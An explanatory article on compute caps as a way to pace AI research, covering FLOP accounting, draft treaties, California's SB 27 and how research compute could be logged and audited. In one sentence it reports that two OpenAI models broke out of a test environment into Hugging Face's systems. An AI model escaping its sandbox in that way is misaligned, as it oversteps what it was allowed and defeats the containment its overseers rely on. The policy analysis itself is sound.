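# Compute Caps on AI Research: Verification, Accuracy and Tightening

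## What a compute cap is and why it is proposed

A compute cap is a limit, set by law or agreement, on the computing power ("compute") that a developer may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models or to run the experiments that lead to better ones. Supporters want to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, usually to give safety research, oversight and lawmaking time to catch up. So far, caps exist mainly in draft treaties and bills.

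A compute cap is attractive because outsiders can measure computing. Chips are physical objects, and how much computing they do depends on their number, speed and running time. But nobody knows precisely how much AI progress a given amount of computing yields, so a regulator could confirm that a company had kept to its limit and still not know how much the limit had slowed its progress.

### Compute, FLOP and chip-hours

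AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, and engineers measure this work in FLOP or chip-hours. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers write the very large totals as powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP means ten to the power of 25 operations. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

Converting between FLOP and chip-hours requires only the chip's speed and a rough estimate of how heavily it is used. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft that would restrict training worldwide, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 1e22 FLOP, or roughly 2,700 chip-hours. At the same rate, a run of 1e25 FLOP would take 2.7 million chip-hours, or 16,000 H100s working for a week. Most large companies own chips of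 very different speeds, so Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose converting them all into "H100-equivalents" before adding them up.

Companies use this computing for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model, such as the next version of a chatbot, by running a vast amount of text through a neural network for weeks and adjusting the network along the way. Experiments test ideas for better models. For example, a researcher might train two small models on the same text, add school textbooks for one of them, and see which does better at arithmetic. Inference is running a finished model, as when a customer asks a chatbot to reword an email.

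Inference can also be used for research. If a company has AI agents write the code for its next model, the compute they use contributes to AI progress as a training run does, and Dean and Larsen count it as research compute. The term covers training, experiments, and AI agents doing research.

People who discuss the cost of a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) often mean only the final training run, which is a small part of the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Press reports that Epoch AI collected put the company's inference spending that year at $1.8 billion. These figures cover one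 company in one year, and the industry as a whole looks quite different. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference takes most of the world's AI compute, and cited an estimate of 90% from Amazon's cloud business. The two findings are compatible because a cloud provider mostly serves people who use AI, while OpenAI in 2024 was mainly building new models.

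### How compute produces better AI

The more familiar route from compute to progress runs through bigger training runs. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that relate the size of a run to the quality of the model. If L is the model's error in predicting the next word of a text and C is the training compute, then, for a given design, L falls roughly as a power of C:

L ∝ C^(−α)

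where α is a positive constant that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Under this rule each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. Steady improvement therefore needs compute to grow exponentially, and for more than a decade it did. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold over 13 years. The chips themselves improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years. Companies made up the difference by buying far more of them.

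Scaling laws predict average error better than they predict particular skills. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, although critics attribute part of that abruptness to all-or-nothing scoring, where a nearly correct answer to a maths problem gets no credit.

Compute also matters because researchers use it to look for better algorithms, meaning better network designs and training methods. More chips let them try more ideas, and an idea that works lets the next model reach the same quality with less computing. Effective compute is the usual measure that combines hardware and algorithms. It is the number of operations performed multiplied by the algorithm's efficiency relative to a baseline. If a team finds an algorithm three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 1e25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3e25 FLOP before, so its effective compute is 3e25 FLOP.

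A law that limits every training run to 1e25 FLOP restricts compute but not algorithmic efficiency, so the models that companies may lawfully build keep getting better for as long as algorithms do. Limiting the compute for experiments is meant to slow that algorithmic progress. How well this works depends on how much compute new ideas need, which is not obvious. The transformer, the 2017 network design on which language models are built, needed about as much data and compute as researchers already had. Sastry and colleagues cite it to show what human expertise contributes.

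### Why regulators look to compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few firms supply it.

Large data centres are detectable mostly because of their size and electricity use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a large data centre can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. One estimate put the number of data centres above 100 megawatts at only about 140 in 2023. A regulator cannot tell from a satellite image whether a data centre is training a model or running a video service, and most data centres mix AI with other work, so the regulator still needs the operator's records. If developers learn to spread training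 across many smaller sites, the buildings will also be harder to identify.

"Excludable" means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, as a last resort by cutting the power. A chip running one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. Ideas such as algorithms are different because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

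Compute is quantifiable because chips have published speeds and an inspector can count them. There is no comparable measure of research talent; citation counts, for instance, favour older scientists. A major complication for caps is that a data centre's capacity is different from the compute that went into a particular model, and as of 2024 the methods for measuring the latter were not fully standard.

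A few firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires, and one manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Use is less concentrated than production. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A cap on those companies' own chips would leave out a very large pool of compute, some of which they could rent.

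Sastry and colleagues discuss compute caps as one option among many, and note that the paper's 19 authors disagreed about which options were desirable. They warn that clumsy controls could expose trade secrets, intrude on privacy and concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing.

### How a cap differs from the thresholds already in law

Governments have used compute thresholds before. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government when they trained a model with more than 1e26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 1e23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump later revoked it. The European Union included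 a compute threshold in its AI Act in June 2024, and California's legislature included one in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed.

None of these measures made it unlawful to train above a certain size. Developers who crossed the threshold took on duties, such as reporting or safety work, but could go on building. A compute cap prohibits training above its limit, whatever other duties the developer meets.

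Choosing the right number matters more for a cap than for a reporting threshold. A misplaced threshold creates some paperwork or lets a model escape a check it should have had, while a misplaced cap stops harmless work or fails to slow anything. Caps can use the same measurements as thresholds, so *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats existing thresholds as a precedent for treaties.

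### From a draft treaty to calls for pacing

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft co-written with Akash Wasil, was an early detailed proposal for a worldwide cap and appeared in the same autumn as Biden's order. Above 1e21 FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", states would have to regulate developers, for example through outside audits and information security rules. Above 1e24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", they would have to prohibit the development, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems.

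The ban would have started at a hundredth of the compute at which the US order required only notification. Because it covered possession and use, it would also have applied to systems above the threshold that companies had already built. The draft describes both numbers as "imperfect proxies" for dangerous capability and says states are expected to lower them as algorithms improve, with a review conference at least once a year. A new international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superhuman AI safely.

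For the next few years, until the summer of 2026, limits of this kind had little support from the people running the leading companies. On July 28 of that year, employees of those companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by August 2. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They feared that such research could advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

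The letter asked for the means to slow down, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet or mention a compute cap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought this restraint explained its reach, since people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In an early tally that Mowshowitz reprinted, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. This small minority included chief scientists and company founders.

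Two circumstances help explain the timing. The first is that days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second is competition. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs wanted rules that would bind all of them at once and a neutral party to check compliance.

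Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signers, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models now. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their misbehaviour. He argued that current models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with global coordination. His list of steps gives no figure for compute. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

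Amodei's motives came under attack at once. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's claim that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer was also open to dispute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence and found good support for the claim that AI was taking over more of AI research, but much less for the claim that this was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests showed a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests did not as of August 2026.

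IFP also complained that "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different policies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines it more narrowly as influencing the date at which developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified level of capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose work includes Dean and Larsen's accounting scheme, favours limits on compute because they are "quantitative and verifiable", but concedes that the speed of progress is only a rough stand-in for the risk. Such a limit reached the California legislature in December 2026 as SB 27, a bill that would cap the share of compute the largest developers may devote to research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the same group in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and disclose that they advised one of its co-sponsors.

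## Choosing what to limit

SB 27 would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to research, while the 2023 treaty draft would have capped the size of a training run. Lawmakers could also limit a company's total research compute over some period, or the number of chips it may connect. The choice matters because a company will tend to move its work to whatever the rule doesn't limit.

A hypothetical company with 100,000 H100 chips illustrates the differences. If 16 H100s perform 1e22 FLOP in a week, the company's chips perform about 6e25 FLOP a week.

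### Four quantities

A run limit is a maximum number of operations for training any single model. With a run limit of 1e24 FLOP, the imaginary company could still train about 60 models of that size every week and test as many ideas as it liked.

A research budget caps the total operations a company spends on research over a period, such as a quarter. Final runs, experiments and AI agents all draw on the same budget, so the company gains nothing by splitting one large run into many small ones. With a budget of 1e26 FLOP a quarter, the imaginary company could use about an eighth of its chips for research and would have to find other work for the rest. Buying more chips would not raise the budget. But the regulator has to decide which computing counts as research. And if every company gets its own budget, the industry's total grows with each new company.

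A cluster limit restricts how many chips a developer may connect together. An inspector can check it by counting hardware, without knowing what any chip is computing. But the same cluster can run a customer-service chatbot or train a model, and the limit treats both alike. A small cluster can also finish a large training run if it has enough time.

A research-share cap limits the percentage of a company's compute that goes to research. If C is everything the company computes in a period and s is the permitted share, its research compute R must satisfy

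R ≤ s × C

This rule does not limit C. If the company has been using 60% of its compute for research and a new law allows 20%, its research compute falls to a third of the old level, then returns to that level once the company owns three times as many chips. Unless the regulator keeps lowering s, research compute will grow as fast as the company's stock of chips. A share cap is commercially attractive because the company can still buy hardware and earn money from it.

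Requiring a minimum share of compute for other uses has the same effect as capping the share for research. If a company must use at least 70% of its compute for customers, at most 30% remains for research. The two rules differ in how they treat computing that nobody can classify. A cap leaves it out of the research total, which helps the company comply. ARequired minimum gives the company a reason to document what the computing was for, because unclassified computing doesn't count towards the customer share.

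| Quantity limited | What the limit restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | The size of the largest model | Experiments, the number of runs, heavy inference |
| Total research operations over a period | Training, experiments and AI agents together | Ideas that need little compute; new companies with budgets of their own |
| Chips in one cluster | How quickly anyone can finish a large run | What the chips are doing; long runs on small clusters |
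| Share of compute spent on research, or a minimum share for other uses | The balance between research and other work | Growth in the company's total compute; research that other firms do for it |

### What a run limit leaves out

A run limit works best when a model's ability comes mainly from one large training run. But much of the compute behind current models goes into other work. Epoch AI estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. A run limit would have affected the other nine-tenths only where a single experiment exceeded it.

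Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines inference and training. A model attempts a problem many times, which is inference. A program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely, which is training. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) needs about 2N operations to write one token, or word fragment, and about 6N to learn from one. If the developer generates 16 attempts of equal length at each problem and trains only on the best, it uses 32N operations for writing for every 6N for learning. A run limit that counted only the learning would miss about 84% of these operations. A better definition would count both, but the developer could then keep the writing out of the count by having a different model write the attempts and training on the finished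 text.

A developer can also get more out of a trained model by using more compute for inference. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best result. A company can also run thousands of copies at once as research agents. None of this changes the model's training compute. If a model with 100 billion parameters used its full allowance of 1e24 FLOP in training, writing a million tokens of reasoning would take about 2e17 FLOP. It could do that for about five million problems before its inference compute equalled its training compute.

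Extra inference only partly substitutes for a bigger model. The developer has to run it again for every new problem, and extra attempts help most where someone can easily check the answers, as with computer code. A run limit therefore still makes strong performance more expensive. But the developer can train its next model on the best of those answers, which makes the improvement last without repeating the inference. The next model's training run still stays within the limit.

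### The MIRI agreement: a run limit and a research ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose founder and president co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and compliance checks.

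Under the agreement, the coalition would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, and could train freely below 1e22 FLOP. Several strong models of 2025 were only a little over the Strict Threshold. The draft cites estimates of about 4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5e24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using models like these because the ban applies to new training. The 2023 treaty draft also covered possession and use, so people would have lost access to them.

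States would also have to find existing AI chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones as they leave the factory. Monitoring would apply to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and the first step would be to establish whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The cluster rule helps enforce the run limit, because a developer that kept its cluster at 16 H100s to avoid monitoring would need about 100 weeks to perform 1e24 FLOP. An illegal run would therefore take years or require joining several clusters.

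None of this would stop a researcher from finding a method that gets more out of 1e24 FLOP. The agreement therefore adds a legal ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, which the coalition would enforce partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban covers experiments that a run limit misses, as well as research that AI agents carry out by inference on existing models. But it lacks much of what made compute attractive to regulators. A graduate student with eight chips and a good idea about training efficiency breaks no compute limit, so someone would have to judge whether the idea is forbidden.

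The draft acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technical lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear large costs. MIRI's researchers believed the design would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but warned that later advances in AI could weaken it. They also conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

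### The August 2026 proposal: minimum shares

The AI Futures Project looked for something the US government could impose on its own companies soon. It wrote its proposals in under a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and called them tentative. One proposal would require each frontier company to use at least a set share of its compute, for example 70%, on inference for outside customers, and at least another share, for example 25%, on safety research whose results it publishes. With those figures, at most 5% would be left for training, experiments and AI agents that improve the company's models.

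A limit of five percent would be a drastic cut. According to Epoch AI's figures, research and development accounted for almost three-quarters of OpenAI's combined spending on research and inference compute in 2024. If that share still held, the rule would cut the company's capability research to about a fifteenth of its current level, though the company could keep buying chips.

The customer minimum counts only external inference. A company that runs thousands of copies of its own model as research agents has to fit them into the remaining 5%, so the rule covers inference that a run limit ignores. As the group pointed out, though, an outside firm could pay for access to the model, use it to produce training data or graded attempts at problems, and sell the results back to the developer. This would still count as serving a customer. The developer could also train on its customers' conversations.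 The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, with auditors inside each company to check.

The safety minimum depends on publication because the group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research. Much research mixes the two, and the company knows far more about it than any official. With publication, a company that used its safety compute to make its models stronger would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

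A publication requirement may push safety work towards less relevant systems, because a company will not want to run safety experiments on its best confidential code if it must then release that code. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it goes to capability work. Companies would publish results by default but could withhold approved items, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. If the arrangement produced safety research without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum towards 25%.

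Some leakage seems unavoidable. When the group modelled the effect of its figures, it assumed that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's total compute would, doubling the effective research share to 10%. This implies that a fifth of the safety compute leaks into capability work, a modelling choice that the group does not support with measurements. If half leaked, the effective share would be 17.5%, more than three times the nominal 5%.

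The same rule can produce a pause if the customer minimum is set at 100%. A company could then do no frontier training and would have to leave any spare chips idle. Its staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and a company that expected the rule might generate training data in advance.

### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors are California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. The legislature has not yet considered it. The session starts in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

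The bill applies to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 1e25 FLOP. Becker said this would cover the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

From April 1, 2027, these developers could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and development. Lifland and colleagues list training, experiments and running AI agents as research under the bill, so the cap covers the main activities that a run limit misses. The bill pairs the cap with a waiting period before a company may use a new model in its own research. Both the percentage and the length of the waiting period are still blank. In August, the AI Futures Project had recommended that a government choose to limit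 either the share of compute used for research or the models used for it. By December, its researchers thought the two worked well together, because the cap would slow progress immediately and the waiting period would matter more after AI had taken over the research.

April is a very early effective date for a bill introduced in December. Most California statutes take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, and an earlier start requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in each house.

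The regulator would be the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. From July 2027 it could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads these powers as potentially including "full speed limits and even absolute limits on capability advancement". Using them would require formal findings and a review of less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary that draws on the senator's press release.

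Each month the developers would publish a "frontier visibility report" on what their models can do and how they divided their compute. The reports would also include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. The bill requires independent verification only from October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit the reports and would depend on the companies' figures. Lifland and colleagues consider this too slow. Their median forecasts for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers all fall in 2027. If they are right, the checks would begin after the period that matters most. The delay is less worrying if progress is slower, but 18 months of unaudited reports would weaken any cap.

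Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and civil fines. The maximum fine for each violation is $1 million a day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, and the bill leaves that percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, a violation that continued for a year would cost up to $365 million. OpenAI spent more than ten times that on research compute in 2024, so a company might treat the fixed amount as a cost of doing business, and the deterrent depends on the revenue percentage. Lifland and colleagues also note that the bill has no criminal penalties.

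Early reactions from people who worry about AI risk were mostly favourable. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill but wrote that he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He thinks that risk is now worth taking because AI may soon improve itself without much human help. He also reported that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, supported other parts of the bill but worried about limiting a fraction of compute. The same legislature already has a stricter bill before it, SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium.

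### The exemption for models below 1e25 FLOP

The most detailed criticism of SB 27 comes from Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it. They think its treatment of smaller models could undo much of its effect. Both the cap and the waiting period apply to models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with models just below that threshold. The imaginary company with 100,000 H100s could train about six such models every week.

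How much this matters depends on how good such models are. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both used less than 1e25 FLOP, according to estimates in the MIRI draft, which described such models as near the frontier in 2025. Lifland and colleagues think algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough that a newly trained model below the line would beat the older, larger models a company could use after a waiting period of several months.

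That claim is demanding, because if the older model used 1e26 FLOP, a new one trained with 1e25 FLOP would need algorithms ten times as efficient to match it. The claim is more plausible if AI is already speeding up research, but the Institute for Progress found only limited evidence of that in its review. Still, the concern does not depend on the exact speed, because any further progress in algorithms makes the exemption more useful to a company that wants to avoid the cap.

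The same number also affects which companies the bill covers. According to Lifland and colleagues, the $1 billion test counts only research spending on models above 1e25 FLOP, so a company could fall below $1 billion and escape the cap by moving enough of its work to smaller models. They suspect the company would lose little by doing this, and they recommend removing or rewriting the exemption.

People who fear overregulation want a higher threshold instead. In October the technology investor David Sacks attacked a different proposal, a federal draft that he attributed to Anthropic, for treating models above 1e25 FLOP as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", including startups. More small companies will reach 1e25 FLOP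 as training gets cheaper.

California could meet both objections if its bill counted all of a company's AI research spending towards the $1 billion threshold, then applied the cap to all of that company's AI research. Large developers could no longer avoid the cap by working with small models, and the spending test would still exempt startups, whatever the size of their models. Companies under the cap would have more to report, since every small experiment would count.

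### Research by outside firms

Under SB 27, a large developer could also have others do its research. A startup could use the developer's newest model for AI research without a waiting period, and the computing would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that the results would get back to the developer.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and spends 40 on research, but the law caps research at 30%. The developer could persuade a friendly startup to take over some of the research and sell the startup 10 units of inference to do it. The developer would then report 30 units of research and 70 of other uses, which complies with the cap. The two companies together would still do 40 units of research, and the developer would earn money from the sale.

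The rules in the August proposal would block part of this, since the developer could neither buy AI-generated data from the startup nor train on the records of its sessions. They would not stop the developer from buying the startup, hiring its staff or reading what it publishes. A broader rule could treat research that a developer commissions or pays for as its own. That rule would still not cover a startup that acts on its own initiative and sells itself a year later. A rule strict enough to cover that case would probably burden many ordinary customers who use AI to write software.

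The sponsors do not answer either criticism in the press coverage of the bill's launch, and they spoke before Lifland and colleagues published theirs. At the launch they argued mainly that the bill was urgent. White reports that Becker said AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it" and that competition was crowding out safety checks. According to Focal News, Bonta told reporters that he did not expect Congress to act. The legislature can still amend the bill, which needs figures for the percentage, the waiting period and the revenue-based fine before it can take effect.

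## Counting research compute and auditing the count

A cap like SB 27's works only if someone can find out what share of its compute a company uses for research. Outsiders can't do this well. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that companies know how much compute they used to train each model but rarely publish it. Epoch AI's researchers estimate the missing figures from indirect evidence, and their estimates can be off by a factor of up to 30. They have no estimate for about half the models in the chart Ritchie discusses, and the models without estimates are mostly frontier models. A regulator would therefore have to start from the companies' own records.

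The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish a "verified compute allocation disclosure", a regular report, checked by an outside auditor, of how a company used its compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs something like it. For example, during SB 27's waiting period, a developer could test its newest model, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate research. An inspector would have to tell these uses apart, as under a cap.

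Lifland has only medium confidence in the argument. Dean and Larsen published a detailed version a week later and are "not very confident in any given detail". Some companies are also interested. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies measure three things, including compute allocation, and gave a snapshot of the company's own figures.

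### Logging the work

Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. Between reports, the company keeps a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry records the type of work, who ran it, the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. Research entries also identify the code and data, and inference entries give the model and the number of tokens. One entry in their sample log is a training job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's recent GB200 chips, listed under the name of the researcher who started it.

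The log's entries also refer to each other. If an AI agent launches an experiment, the experiment's entry lists the agent, and the agent's entry lists the experiment. Without these links, an agent designing training runs overnight would look much like an employee using a chatbot to edit a spreadsheet. The log also records whether the company later trained on the results of customers' use of a model.

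The log has to cover much more than the main training run. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers now also use significant compute to generate artificial training data, train one model on another's output, and have models practise reasoning problems.

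The count also has to include chips that the developer rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some frontier developers rent most of their computing from other companies, so a list of the chips a developer owns could miss most of the computing it uses. Renting does help an auditor, who can compare the developer's log with the cloud provider's bills.

Some customers have agreements under which the AI company doesn't keep their conversations. For these customers, Dean and Larsen would log the account, the model and the number of tokens, but no transcript. An auditor could see that a customer received 41 million tokens, but not whether they were legal summaries or training data for a new AI model.

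### Converting chips into one unit

The company then converts its chip-hours into H100-equivalents. A large developer may need conversion rates for several generations of Nvidia chips and for chips designed by Google and Amazon.

No single conversion rate between chips is right for every kind of work. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 3.2 times as many operations per second as the older A100, but moves data to and from memory only about 1.6 times as fast. Training a large model depends mainly on arithmetic speed, while generating text for customers often depends more on memory speed.

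The choice of measure can decide whether a company is within the law. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100s for research and 100,000 A100s to serve customers. The A100s are equivalent to about 31,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, which makes research 24% of the company's compute. They are equivalent to about 62,000 H100s by memory speed, which makes research 14%. The company would therefore exceed a 15% cap under the first measure but not the second.

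The choice of rate would not affect the shares if the company used the same mix of chips for both kinds of work. It matters most when a company does its research on new chips and serves customers on old ones. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion rates, which would let outsiders redo the calculations. A law that caps research compute should probably go further and set the rates itself, because otherwise each company can choose the rates that favor it.

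Chip-hours also don't measure how much of a chip's capacity is used. A chip that sits idle for half of each hour because its data hasn't arrived counts the same as a busy one, so a company can get more research out of the same reported hours by writing better software.

### What counts as capability research

The company then sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else. Dean and Larsen propose using both AI and human reviewers, since the log would be far too long for people to read in full. They define capability research as work that makes the company's models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and AI agents' work supporting any of these.

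They admit that a crisp definition is difficult, and would accept some vagueness as long as no company could make large capability gains with computing it had labelled as something else. Under their wording, work with "any" positive effect on capabilities counts as capability research, but work with "minimal" effects falls into the other group. A project that makes a model 0.1% better at coding fits both descriptions, so legislators would have to specify which group it belongs to.

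Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt a fuller definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They are close to the other supporters of caps, since Westover co-wrote the AI Futures Project's analysis of SB 27 and Larsen commented on drafts of their definition. Westover and Sheffield want a definition under which cutting the compute for capability work would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies rearranged or renamed their projects to avoid the label. It should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a project, even when they disagree about how useful the project is.

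The authors don't think any definition can identify exactly the work that ends up improving AI. They would much rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss one that improves AI. Wrongly including a project leaves the company with a little less compute for other research, while wrongly excluding a whole type of project gives the company a place to continue its research without limit and a strong incentive to move more work there.

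They also think it doesn't matter how the definition treats activities that need very little compute. This makes auditing manageable, because a few large jobs can use more compute than thousands of small ones. But a project that uses little compute can still produce a valuable idea, such as the transformer.

Westover and Sheffield would leave three kinds of work out of the capability total: giving outsiders access to models, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The last two are hard to separate from capability research.

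**Safety work.** Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its users don't want, and also makes it a better research assistant. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can help people supervise the model, and the developer can also use the tool to grade answers for the next round of training. Both projects would count towards the cap under Dean and Larsen's definition.

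If safety projects with useful side effects count towards the cap, a company with a 15% allowance would have to choose between such a project and one that only makes its models stronger. Commercial pressure favours the second, so some valuable safety research might never happen. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies could publish their safety research instead of having a regulator classify it. It also described an option where auditors estimate how much a company would gain by building the results into its best models, and the government adjusts the required amount of safety research to match. That would avoid a strict yes-or-no decision, but auditors would have to predict the value of unfinished research, which is hard even for the researchers doing it.

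**Product work.** Teaching a model to fill in a bank's forms probably does little for AI research. Improving a coding assistant is also product work, but the company's researchers can use the same assistant to write experiments. If engineers reduce the compute a model needs to run, the company can charge customers less and run more research agents on the same chips. A rule that errs toward over-counting would count the coding and efficiency work as research, but not the work on the bank's forms.

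**Evaluations.** A company might test a finished model to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, which is safety work. It might also test 50 small models to find out which training method worked best, which is part of an experiment. Both jobs can run similar software. Dean and Larsen's sample log includes a research job that runs a script called "evals.py", and an auditor couldn't tell its purpose from the name alone. The links in the log would help by showing whether another training run followed from the results. A simple rule would be to exempt tests of finished models that a law or published safety policy requires, and to count all others.

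IFP, which is outside the AI Futures Project's circle, still considered it an open question in August 2026 which activities to restrict. It proposed restricting only automated research that is likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. This would leave more of the harmless research unrestricted, but auditors would have to judge both a project's purpose and how dangerous it is.

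The simplest solution is to count everything an AI company does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that this would satisfy all their criteria. No one would have to sort the company's work into categories, and the company couldn't avoid the cap by relabeling its research. But a company with a 15% cap would have to leave 85% of its computing capacity unused. Westover and Sheffield prefer a more complicated definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

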